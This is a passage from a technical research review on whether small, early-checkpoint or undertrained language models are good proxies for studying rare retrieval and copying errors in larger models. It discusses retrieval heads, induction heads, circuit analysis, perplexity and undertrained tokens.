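Turnover among heads doesn't by itself refute the third premise. Dahiya and Blondin cite earlier work in which the broad algorithm persisted while the heads that carried it out changed, and an error could likewise keep its cause while moving to different heads. But because of turnover, researchers can't assume that a head with the same number is the same component at every checkpoint. They should check what it does at each one before transplanting it or comparing its errors across checkpoints.

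### Do retrieval heads form late?

Retrieval heads, which copy a requested passage out of a long text, might keep changing for much longer. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) counted them in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, spanning 84 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The model had around 100 retrieval heads for about the first 2 trillion tokens. The count then rose sharply and stayed between 300 and 449, apart from one brief dip to 112.

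If retrieval circuits more than triple in size halfway through training, even a checkpoint trained on a trillion tokens could be a poor proxy for the final model. But two studies of models trained further on long texts provide evidence against this.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion parameters, while 200 billion tokens of extra training extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They ranked all its heads by retrieval score and compared the top 30 at successive checkpoints. Over the first 20 billion tokens, 24 heads stayed in the top 30. After that, 28 or 29 stayed from each checkpoint to the next. The heads' scores rose, and Liang and colleagues conclude that ordinary pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, while long-context training mostly strengthens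 them.

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, found much the same in models with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained three designs, which differed in the size of each head's vectors, on 100 billion tokens of short texts and then on 8 billion tokens of long ones. The table gives averages over three runs of each design:

| Length of a head's vectors | Retrieval heads before long texts | Retrieval heads after | Present both times |
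|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Long-context training kept nearly all the existing heads. In the first design, it also added three heads to the original four, so it doesn't always just strengthen existing heads.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Bayram counted the heads that scored above 0.1, while Liang and colleagues mainly tracked which heads ranked highest. If 200 heads rise from 0.08 to 0.11 while the scores of the top 30 also improve, the count rises by 200 but the top 30 are still the same heads. In one model, Liang and colleagues saw the number of heads above their threshold rise while the top 30 hardly changed.

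The studies also define a retrieval head differently. Liang and colleagues and Tokui and colleagues use the score from Wu and colleagues, which counts only literal copying. Bayram uses a quicker test, which a head passes if the token it attends to most, at the position where the answer begins, is anywhere in the needle. A head can pass this test without copying anything. When Bayram compared it with a stricter copying score, the two sets of heads overlapped by 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B, measured as in Xu's study.

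The late counts look suspicious for other reasons too. OLMo-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so 300 to 449 would be 29% to 44% of them, compared with the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found in other models. In the finished OLMo-2, Bayram detected only 81 to 95. A later stage of training may have undone most of the increase, since the 45 checkpoints come from the first stage, or the detection settings may have differed.

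The smaller set of heads in the finished model matters for retrieval. Ablating 87 of its heads lowered accuracy on the needle test from 100% to 0%, while ablating 87 random heads had no effect. No such experiment shows that the extra heads in the late checkpoints had any effect.

Timing may explain the rest of the disagreement. The increase in OLMo-2 happened during ordinary pretraining, whereas Hunyuan-A13B had finished that stage before Liang and colleagues began measuring. Their conclusion that pretraining determines the heads is compatible with a late change during pretraining. OLMo-2 also had about 100 retrieval heads at the first checkpoint studied, and these could be a stable core like the one in the other models.

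Different definitions and training stages could therefore explain the whole conflict, but nobody has tested this by applying the stricter score to the OLMo-2 checkpoints and tracking both the top-ranked heads and the number of heads detected. Until someone does, the evidence that retrieval circuits are rebuilt after 2 trillion tokens is weak, because it comes from one training run and a loose detector.

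Hunyuan-A13B also kept changing after it stopped making errors on a test. Its needle score was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens of long-context training and stayed at 100% beyond 50 billion, but the probability it gave to the right answer kept rising until about 150 billion. Between 50 billion and about 150 billion tokens, a researcher counting failures on this test would have had none to study.

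### Starting a passage and continuing it

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* that starting to recall a sequence and continuing it can be separate skills, learned at different times. This report has so far treated retrieval as one skill that a checkpoint has to some degree.

They trained a small transformer, with 2.4 million parameters, on series of five-number vectors. A random matrix $U$ governs each series, so that every vector determines the next:

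$$x_{i+1} = U x_i$$

The researchers cut several series into segments, shuffled the segments together and marked each with a label for its series. When a label reappears, its series resumes where it stopped. To predict the first vector after the label, the model has to remember which series the label belongs to. From the second vector on, it can ignore the label, because the vector it has just seen reveals which series has resumed.

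The model could continue a resumed series well before it could use the label to predict how the series would resume, although using the label might seem easier. Daniels and colleagues then used *edge pruning*, which removes connections between a model's components to find which ones a task depends on. They found that predicting the first vector and predicting the second relied on completely distinct circuits.

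The toy task isn't quite retrieval, since the model has to compute the next vector instead of copying it. But the researchers found a similar gap in OLMo checkpoints on a translation task with examples in the prompt. The models could continue a translation before they could reliably start one. This difference in timing doesn't show that OLMo uses separate circuits.

The same division would make sense for copying a passage, since an induction head can supply every token of the needle except the first. A checkpoint could therefore have good induction heads and still fail nearly every needle test at the first token.

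A researcher can check for this by supplying the first token of the answer. If the checkpoint then completes the passage correctly, its errors come from failing to find it, and the checkpoint may be a reasonable proxy for a mature model that starts copying the wrong passage. It would be a poor proxy for the errors Wen and colleagues found in long copies, where a model can start correctly and go wrong hundreds of symbols later.

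## Smaller models trained to the end

The copying circuit in an early checkpoint may be about to change. A smaller model that has finished training avoids this problem and needs little enough compute to run on millions of prompts. But a researcher must first show that it copies in the same way as the larger model, and then that it fails in the same way.

### The same algorithm at different sizes

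Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provided the best evidence on the first point. They followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models:

- giving the name that appears only once in a sentence about Mary and John
- choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
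- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

Only the first is a retrieval task. The researchers measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and examined the internals of those with up to 2.8 billion.

All the models except the smallest reached about the same final score on each task, and they learned it after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, more parameters didn't speed up learning. On the two-name task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model. The attention heads used for these tasks also appeared at similar times. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. *Name-mover heads*, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the final position, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

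For the two-name task, Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John".
3. The name-mover heads copy "Mary", and copy suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

They then tested whether each step still mattered at later checkpoints and in larger models. For each step, they ablated the relevant heads and divided the effect on the logit difference by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. In every model from 160M to 2.8B, the ratios stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even though individual heads started or stopped taking part. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens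 and stopped being one at 30 billion.

This is good support for the first premise of the proxy argument, that the small and the large model use the same procedure. But the 160M circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger ones. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits (the correlation was 0.72 for this task), so a small model may lack some parts of a large model's circuit, along with the errors those parts cause.

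All of this evidence comes from one model family, and the same type of head can have a different effect in another. Copy suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the logit of the correct name, but they help in Pythia by lowering the logit of the wrong name. If such a head failed to respond to a prompt, an error would become more likely in Pythia and less likely in GPT-2 small.

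### What an 80% circuit leaves out

These circuits explain correct answers. Tigges and colleagues scored every connection between a model's components, then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations on all the others with activations from a different prompt. This is a sensible way to find how a model usually does a task, but it can easily miss the cause of a rare error.

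Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 on almost every prompt. One head does nothing on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the remaining prompt it lowers the difference by 3.5, which makes the answer wrong. Its average effect is

$$\frac{999 \times 0 + 1 \times (-3.5)}{1000} = -0.0035$$

or about 0.1% of the model's average logit difference. A search based on averages has no reason to include this head. A stricter threshold than 80% wouldn't help, because leaving out a harmful head improves the circuit's score. The resulting circuit would get all 1,000 prompts right, and it would contain no trace of the one error the researcher wanted to explain.

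The search may also include no errors. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for the two-name task, and a set that small would probably contain no failures if the error rate were 1 in 1,000.

Running the same search on a model that often fails creates a different problem. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits found at early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are "generally not meaningful". One likely reason is that the threshold is a share of the model's own performance. If the average logit difference is close to zero, 80% of it is also close to zero, and many unrelated sets of connections could reach it. The 70M model never learned the two-name task, so the researchers left it out of their analysis of the algorithm, and their evidence that small and large models work alike does not cover the finished model that failed most.

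### Where errors are common

A later study did include the 70M model, on a purer copying task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on sequences of random words. Each sequence had five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and drew each sequence from a single band or from a mixture of all four.

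The 70M model got 30% of sequences right in the rarest band and 67% in the most common one. The other four models, from 160M to 1.4B, got at least 92.9% right in every band.

To find a circuit, the researchers removed connections one at a time as long as the model's output barely changed. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found in only one frequency band's circuit helped with words from every band. The different circuits may therefore not mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. In the 1.4B model, these connections improved copying in the other bands 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy.

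The search was also erratic. When the researchers repeated it on new sequences from the same band, the original and new circuits shared about 40% of their combined connections in the 1.4B model and about 80% in the 70M model. Different-looking circuits in a small and a large model are therefore weak evidence that the models copy differently, and researchers have to test what the parts do. To check that such tests can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required ignoring it, and the tests distinguished between them.

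The 70M model differed from the larger models on several measures. Its circuits kept 31% of all connections, compared with 3% to 12% in the larger models. Connections specific to one band improved copying in other bands only 81% as much as in their own. The circuits for rare words were smaller than those for common words, whereas in the larger models they were bigger. The researchers suspect that the 70M model's low accuracy explains this last difference. It could explain the others too, in which case the model might copy by the same method as the larger ones but do it badly. The 70M model makes plenty of errors to study, but it is also the model least certain to resemble the rest.

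The 160M model may be a better choice. If it fails on 7% of sequences, the highest rate in the reported range, collecting 100 failures takes about 1,400 prompts. The right word was among its top five predictions at least 99% of the time, so at that failure rate at least six in seven failures would be near misses. The model can clearly copy, which satisfies the second premise. We still don't know whether its errors have the same cause as a larger model's, because the circuits describe how the models copy in general.

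### Active heads that little depends on

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) shows why a small model can't be matched to a large one simply by checking that both have strong induction heads. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute for every training method at a given size. One version of each model was trained only on ordinary text. Others were also trained on short copying exercises, such as 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, an exercise preceded half of the texts, and this share gradually fell to zero.

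In the two smaller models, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them. The researchers then ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows how much this changed the average score on 19 small tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads ablated | Ordinary text: random heads ablated | With exercises: induction heads ablated | With exercises: random heads ablated |
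|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the model trained on copying exercises depended less on its strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created spare heads that can take over. Across sizes, induction scores were also a poor predictor of how much a model depended on these heads. The highest score was close to 1 in the two smaller models and well below 0.5 in the largest, yet ablation hurt the 1B model more than the 0.5B one.

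This matters for rare errors because the same fault could affect two models differently. If one strong induction head attends to the wrong place, a model that relies on it will probably give a wrong answer, while a model with spare induction heads may still get it right. Two models with equal scores could therefore make very different errors.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Ablating random heads improved the smallest model's score by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. The researchers planned to ablate the top 2% of heads in each layer, but each layer has only 12, 16 or 24 heads, depending on the model, so 2% is less than one head. If they removed one per layer, that was 8% of all heads in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. Many of the tasks also require more than copying.

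### How the mix of errors changes with size

Even if a small model uses the right procedure, most of its errors may be of a kind that larger models seldom make. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave four models questions together with a passage that contained the answer. The table shows how often each one gave exactly the right answer to questions it couldn't answer unaided, and what its failures looked like across all questions:

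| Model size | Right answers | Failures with irrelevant text | Failures with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5B | 10.0% | 64% | 20% |
| 3B | 12.8% | 73% | 7% |
| 7B | 14.6% | 61% | 24% |

The 360M model produced incoherent text every time, so its failures can't show how a model picks the wrong item from a passage. Refusals first appear at 1.5B, but they don't follow a steady trend with size. Pandey attributes the dip at 3B to differences in how the developer tuned each model to follow instructions. Researchers comparing small and large models therefore also have to compare how they were tuned.

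These results probably exaggerate how badly small models use a passage. Pandey counted a passage as suitable if it contained the answer string. The collection covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it had a match for 756 of 1,000 questions. The best search method found a match among its top 20 results for only 23% of questions. Many matches may therefore be accidental, for example when the answer is a year that the passage mentions in another context. Refusing to answer from such a passage would be reasonable and wouldn't be a retrieval error. Pandey also ran the models at reduced numerical precision and scored their answers strictly. Counting partial and wordy answers would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

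*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lost when questions came with random documents, unrelated chats, or passages that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6B to 32B, larger models generally lost less. The biggest improvement came between 4B and 8B, and the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically.

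This plateau limits how useful a smaller model is as a proxy. The 14B model may share many errors with the 32B model, since more than doubling the size barely reduced them. But it fails about as often, so using it saves compute without producing more failures per prompt. The 4B model fails more often, but the jump between 4B and 8B may mean that its errors are of a different kind. The tests also covered mathematics, social bias and software tool use, so the trend doesn't describe retrieval errors alone.

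The clearest measurement of how the mix of errors changes concerns facts recalled from a model's weights, not from its context, so it is only an analogy for copying, though a useful one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model was first given the original text up to the point where the fact appears and had to supply the fact. It was then asked about the same fact in different wordings and from both directions, such as where a band played its first concert and which band first played at that venue. If the model failed both tests, the error was an *encoding failure*. If it passed the first test but couldn't reliably answer the questions, the error was a *recall failure*.

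In Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model. Recall failures increased as the models got larger, peaking at 33% of facts, or 40% when the models had to answer without reasoning first. In GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, recall failures made up more than 70% of errors.

At least 85% of the 1B model's failures were therefore encoding failures, and a researcher who used it as a proxy for GPT-5.2 would mostly study the wrong kind of failure. The third premise is that errors become rarer with size while keeping their cause, but recall failures became more common, because a model can fail to recall a fact only if it has stored it. Similarly, only a model that can copy 300 symbols correctly can lose its place at the 301st, so some copying errors may be more common in larger models than in small ones.

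### Errors from too little capacity

A model can also fail because it is too small for the task, however long it trains. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, calculated how large a one-layer transformer has to be to memorise facts, again in its weights. Suppose it must learn $R$ facts, such as birthplace and occupation, about each of $N$ people. They prove that it can do so if the vector for each token has length

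$$d = 6R \log N + 1$$

In the construction, each person's vector contains a block of numbers for every fact, and the feed-forward network selects the block for the fact being asked about. In experiments with trained models, the required length also grew in proportion to $R \log N$. Doubling the number of facts per person ($R$) or squaring the number of people ($N$) roughly doubles the required length.

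If a model below such a threshold has vectors with too few dimensions to keep all the names apart, it should confuse particular pairs whose vectors happen to be similar, rather than make errors at random. As a rough illustration, each name can be represented by a random direction, and two names counted as confusable if their similarity is above 0.5, where identical directions have a similarity of 1. About 2% of pairs are confusable with 16 dimensions, and about 1 in 90,000 with 64. A small model would then be a useful proxy, because its errors would have the same cause as a larger model's but be far more common. Real models may not follow this pattern, because training can give related names similar vectors, and pairs such as "Mira" and "Mina" might stay close together at any size.

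Pythia-70M made copying errors far more often on rare words than on common ones. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found no significant effect of word frequency. Either the larger models have overcome the difficulty with rare words, or a small effect remains that the tests couldn't detect. Each test set had only 225 sequences, far too few to show whether errors that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000 are more common on rare words.

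A model can also have too little capacity to carry out the procedure at all, like the one-layer transformers that Wen and colleagues proved cannot copy every short string. An error caused by this limit has no counterpart in a deeper model, so it violates the second premise, as an error caused by a missing induction head does.

### Repeated letters in toy and frontier models

Ambiguous matching in repetitive text is the most promising candidate for a shared cause of retrieval failures in small and frontier models. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings. Both these transformers and frontier models copy random strings well but fail on repetitive ones. A model would fail this way if it found its place by matching the last few letters it had written, because those letters can appear in several places in a repetitive string.

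Some arithmetic shows how many letters the small models would have to match. Take a random string of 100 letters, each a or b, and a model that matches the last 12. Any other place in the string fits with probability $1/2^{12}$, so there are about 0.02 wrong matches on average. If 95% of the letters are a, two letters agree with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and the average number of wrong matches rises to about

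$$99 \times 0.905^{12} \approx 30$$

So the same procedure would work on the first string and fail on the second. A model that matched only one letter, like the simplest induction head, would have about 50 wrong matches even in the random string and couldn't copy that string reliably.

The frontier results point to long matches too. In Wen and colleagues' test with 1,000-letter strings of repeated blocks, flipping more letters at random made copying easier. To see whether ambiguous matching predicts this, imagine a copier that looks at the corresponding point in every four-letter block, finds all the places where the preceding letters fit, and picks one of them at random. If each letter flips with probability $p$, the next letter at a wrong place differs from the right one with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 4% for $p = 2\%$ and 32% for $p = 20\%$. The approximate share of letters copied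 wrongly is then:

| Letters matched | 2% of letters flipped | 20% of letters flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 30% |
| 32 | 3% | 0.02% |

With short matches, flipping more letters makes copying harder, because there are still many wrong places to choose from and the letters that follow them now differ more often. With long matches, flipping more letters removes nearly all the wrong places, and the chance of an exact 1,000-letter copy rises from almost zero to more than 80%. Only the second pattern resembles the frontier models. If ambiguous matching is the shared cause, a researcher should therefore look for heads that match long sequences rather than study the one-token induction head. The calculation is crude, because frontier models read tokens that can contain several letters, and a real model could avoid some errors by continuing from the place it last copied.

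Runs of a single character are harder to explain. In a run of 300, nearly every position matches, but only one is followed by the end of the string. A copier that picks a matching position at random would stop with a probability of about 1 in 300 after each character. It could easily produce 224 characters, as Qwen3.5 did in one case, but would practically never reach 79,984, as it did in another. A copier that always chose the most likely next token would never stop, which fits the second case but not the first. If both outputs came from the same settings, ambiguous matching alone can't explain them. Sabry and Belz cite a study that attributes runaway repetition to induction heads that dominate the rest of the model, which would be a different fault from ambiguous matching.

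So far, the evidence that the two kinds of model are alike comes only from their outputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models produced similar-looking repetition through different internal computations, so these two kinds of model could also be producing similar outputs in different ways.

Researchers could test whether a frontier model has jumped to a wrong place in the source using only its outputs, but this evidence is missing. After such a jump, the text following the model's first error should match the source from the wrong place for a while. Because the text uses only two letters, a single wrong letter will always fit somewhere, so the researcher would have to compare a stretch of 20 or more letters with what chance would produce.

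A second experiment would add a different label to each block in the source and ask both kinds of model to copy the labels along with the text. This would make every place in the source unique, so it should fix the errors in both kinds of model. As a control, the same label could be added to every block. That would lengthen the text equally but leave the ambiguity in place, so the errors should remain. The small models would first need training on strings with labels, because otherwise the new symbols could cause errors.

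The third gap is what happens inside a strong model. A researcher could take an open model that copies random strings almost perfectly and examine its copying heads at the first error. If the heads divide their attention among several matching places, and patching in attention to the right place repairs the copy, the small models would be good proxies for this error. If the heads attend to the right place but a wrong letter still gets the higher logit, the error is more like the binding errors that Karim and colleagues studied, and the small models' trouble with repeated letters wouldn't explain it.

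## Undertrained models and inputs seen too rarely in training

A full-sized model can also be weak because its training was too short. It has room for everything a mature model learns, so lack of capacity can't explain its errors. Mature models may also be undertrained on some inputs, because those inputs appear only a handful of times even in a very long training run.

### Short runs and interrupted runs

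Suppose one model finishes a run of 10 billion tokens, and another is a checkpoint saved after the first 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run. They have read the same amount of text, but they will differ because of the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run so that the parameters settle. A common choice is the cosine schedule. Leaving aside a short warm-up and a small minimum, it sets the rate at step $t$ of $T$ to

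$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

When the short run ends, its learning rate is close to zero. At the same point in the long run, the rate is still 98% of its maximum, and the checkpoint usually has a higher loss than the short run's finished model. The data may also differ, since a short run can repeat a small collection of texts while a long run is still partway through a larger one.

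The difference affects how well small models predict the loss of larger ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models with 268 million. Lowering the learning rate over each run cut the squared error of the predictions by 98%. Researchers often use interrupted runs anyway, because one long run provides hundreds of checkpoints. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges using checkpoints in place of shorter runs because training thousands of models was not feasible.

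A high learning rate could add retrieval failures that come and go between training steps, like those Liu and colleagues saw in their flip-flop models. A researcher can check for this by training the checkpoint a little further while lowering the rate to zero. Errors that disappear probably came from stopping while the rate was still high, though the extra training could also have fixed some of them.

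### Equal perplexity, similar predictions

Researchers usually measure how far a model's training has come by its *perplexity*, the exponential of its average loss. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

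Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, asked whether models with the same perplexity also make the same predictions. They used checkpoints of six OPT models, a family released by Meta, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. For each of about 100,000 tokens from a collection of books, the researchers fitted a line to the token's perplexity over successive checkpoints and sorted the tokens by trend:

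- *downward*, if the model was still learning to predict the token
- *stagnated*, if the perplexity stayed within 5% of its average at the start and the end
- *upward*, if the model was getting worse at it

About 60% of tokens fit one of these descriptions, and the rest fluctuated too much to fit any. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3B model after 10% of its training, mostly function words and punctuation, also stagnated in larger models. Smaller models were still improving on tokens that had stagnated in the 175B model. When the 1.3B model was getting worse at a token, larger models typically got worse at it and then better.

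When the researchers plotted these trends against each model's overall perplexity instead of its training compute, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. So did the curves for average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, each with two solved examples in the prompt. However, the 1.3B model never recovered on the tokens it was getting worse at, and the curves for different sizes also diverged on text generated to be likely for the 125M model and unlikely for the 30B model.

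If a small model and an undertrained large one make similar predictions at the same perplexity, a researcher could use whichever takes less compute in place of the other. That similarity fits the evidence that Pythia models of different sizes use similar circuits. But Xia and colleagues compared interrupted runs, not finished short ones, and their checkpoints start at step 2,000. According to the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads would have begun to form before step 700 in every OPT model. This may be why Xia and colleagues saw no sudden change like the one Olsson and colleagues reported. It also means their result does not cover models without a copying circuit.

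### Rare errors and the average

Perplexity is also a poor guide to rare errors. Suppose that at one token in 10,000, a retrieval failure lowers the probability of the right token from 99% to 1%. This adds about 4.6 nats to the loss on that token but only 0.00046 to the average, which raises a perplexity of 8 to 8.004. By comparison, *Universal scaling law* (2026) closely fits the training curves of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to a single shape, with an average error of 0.31% to 1.32%. The retrieval failures would change perplexity by less than 0.05%, so two models could make different rare errors and still look identical on such a curve.

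Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a stronger version of this for copying. If a transformer with a typical position encoding can copy arbitrarily long strings of zeros with near certainty, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly with a perplexity close to 1, the best possible value. They tested this with a string of zeros that ends in a single 1. If a model gives that 1 a probability of only 1% but gives each of the 999 zeros before it a probability of 100%, its perplexity on the string is about 1.005. In a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed as the string got longer, while the perplexities of this string and the all-zeros string converged.

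They also prove that the training signal from the miscopied string shrinks towards zero. Training adjusts parameters to lower the average loss, and one wrong symbol in a very long string barely changes that average. This is one way an error could persist through a long training run.

Later tests of the equal-perplexity claim give mixed results. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, including transformers and Mamba models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. Models trained on the same data to the same loss also had similar losses on nine downstream tasks. Model size, context length and learning-rate schedule had little effect on this relationship. None of the nine tasks was a dedicated retrieval test, and the researchers leave open whether models with equal losses behave alike.

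Models that perform equally well on standard benchmarks can still differ in retrieval. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares transformers with fixed-state models that match them on those benchmarks, at sizes from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in the input, the transformers recalled at least 99.5% of the requested information, while the fixed-state models recalled between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no fixed-state model exceeded 73.3%.

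The gap can also appear between two transformers. In *State Space Attention*, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained two transformers of the same design and size, the first on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and the second on sequences of about 8,000. Their average losses on 2,000-token texts were almost equal, at 2.615 and 2.623 nats. Both then received the same further training, which included following chains of look-ups through a random string. On chains of 16 look-ups, the first model scored 26%, about chance, and the second scored 99.5%. The first model could learn the task with a higher learning rate, so Çakar and Pehlevan attribute its failure to optimisation. Each model was trained only once, but their losses after pretraining would not have predicted this difference.

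A toy recall task by Daniels and colleagues provides some support for the claim. Models of different sizes, except one they call "tiny", learned to resume a sequence at about the same pretraining loss. Perplexity may therefore be a reasonable guide to when a model learns a retrieval skill, but it can't show which failures remain afterwards.

### Errors that ignore the key

Çakar and Pehlevan also show most clearly how undertrained models retrieve. They inserted statements such as `VAR abc = 41` into short children's stories and asked for the value of one key. Each text had 1,024 characters and between 8 and 16 statements, or 24 in the hardest version. They trained transformers with 19 million parameters, which could attend to the whole text, first to predict stories and then to do the retrieval task.

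Many of the failed models never learned to use a key to find its value. The researchers tested one of them with 64 questions about eight passages. It got eight right, while a successful model got all 64. The failed model gave the same answer to different questions about a passage, so it had learned to output a value from the text but not to use the key to choose one. If each passage had eight questions, a model that answered all eight with the same one of the requested values would score exactly 8 out of 64.

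More training on reading stories largely fixed this. Each row of the table covers 12 runs, with three random seeds for each of four versions of the task. A run counts as solved if the model answers at least 99% of new questions correctly.

| Characters of stories read first | Other change | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| 73 million | None | 6 of 12 |
| 73 million | Names in the stories replaced at random | 3 of 12 |
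| 73 million | Extra supervision about the answer's source | 12 of 12 |
| 998 million | None | 12 of 12 |

The failed models had seen too little ordinary text, not too few examples of the task, since the retrieval training was the same length in every row. The extra supervision worked just as well, which suggests that the models could represent the solution all along but had trouble finding it.

In Karim and colleagues' terms, these are binding errors, because the model gives a possible answer that belongs to another key. They probably resemble a mature model's binding errors only superficially. A mature model that confuses Mira with Mina will usually still give the right codes for the other six people on the list, whereas the failed model gives the same answer to every question. Like the models on Singh and colleagues' plateau, it lacks the step that matches the key, so its errors don't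 satisfy the second premise of the proxy argument.

A model that has learned key matching but is still unreliable would be more useful, though such models may be hard to obtain. Çakar and Pehlevan ran a larger experiment with their own architecture, which keeps only part of a long text in memory. In most short runs, the model either learned to match the key and scored between 64% and 98%, or stayed near 8%. Small differences in training decided the outcome, since repeating a run with the same settings and seed gave about 30% instead of 90%. A researcher looking for an undertrained proxy should therefore train several models and keep those whose answers change correctly with the key.

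### The argument from rare inputs

The best argument for using undertrained models is that a mature model is also undertrained on inputs that were rare in its training data. A word that makes up one in 100 billion tokens appears about 100 times in the training data of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, as often as a one-in-a-million word appears in the data of a model trained on only 100 million. If exposure to a word in training determines whether a model can copy it, the mature model's rare failures on the first word should resemble the undertrained model's ordinary failures on the second. Liu and colleagues found that adding rare flip-flop strings to the training data was the best remedy for errors on those strings, which fits this argument.

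Some tokens allow a direct test because they hardly occur in the training data. This can happen because developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training it, often from a different and smaller collection of texts. Other rare tokens are fragments left over from building longer ones. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" because it is part of the username "TheNitromeFan". If the longer token covers nearly every occurrence, the fragment almost never appears as a separate token in training.

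Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect such tokens from a model's parameters. Every token has an input vector, which the model reads, and an output vector, which determines the token's logit. In many models, the input vector of an unused token stays small or shrinks during training, and the output vectors of unused tokens drift in a similar direction. In OLMo, whose training data is public, these signs closely tracked how often each token had occurred. They then prompted each model to repeat the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, and counted a token as confirmed undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%. In most models, they confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

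Comparing models that share a vocabulary shows how much the training data matters. Pythia and OLMo both use a vocabulary built from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, but OLMo trained on other data. Tests of 993 tokens in each model confirmed 14 as undertrained in a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters and 178 in OLMo 7B. Both models are transformers of similar size, so an architectural limit is unlikely to explain most of these failures.

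The model fails nearly every time a token that was too rare in training appears, so these errors are unusually easy to collect. They hardly lower overall accuracy because such tokens appear so seldom.

### Copying the same string with other tokens

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten finished models by asking each model to repeat the token's string exactly. They then tried to repair the failures without changing the model, by feeding it the same string split into other tokens that it handled well. For each string, they searched for the split that worked best on a set of practice questions.

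| Model | Tokens it failed to repeat | Share of vocabulary | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 7.8% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 8.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 6.8% | 85.0% |

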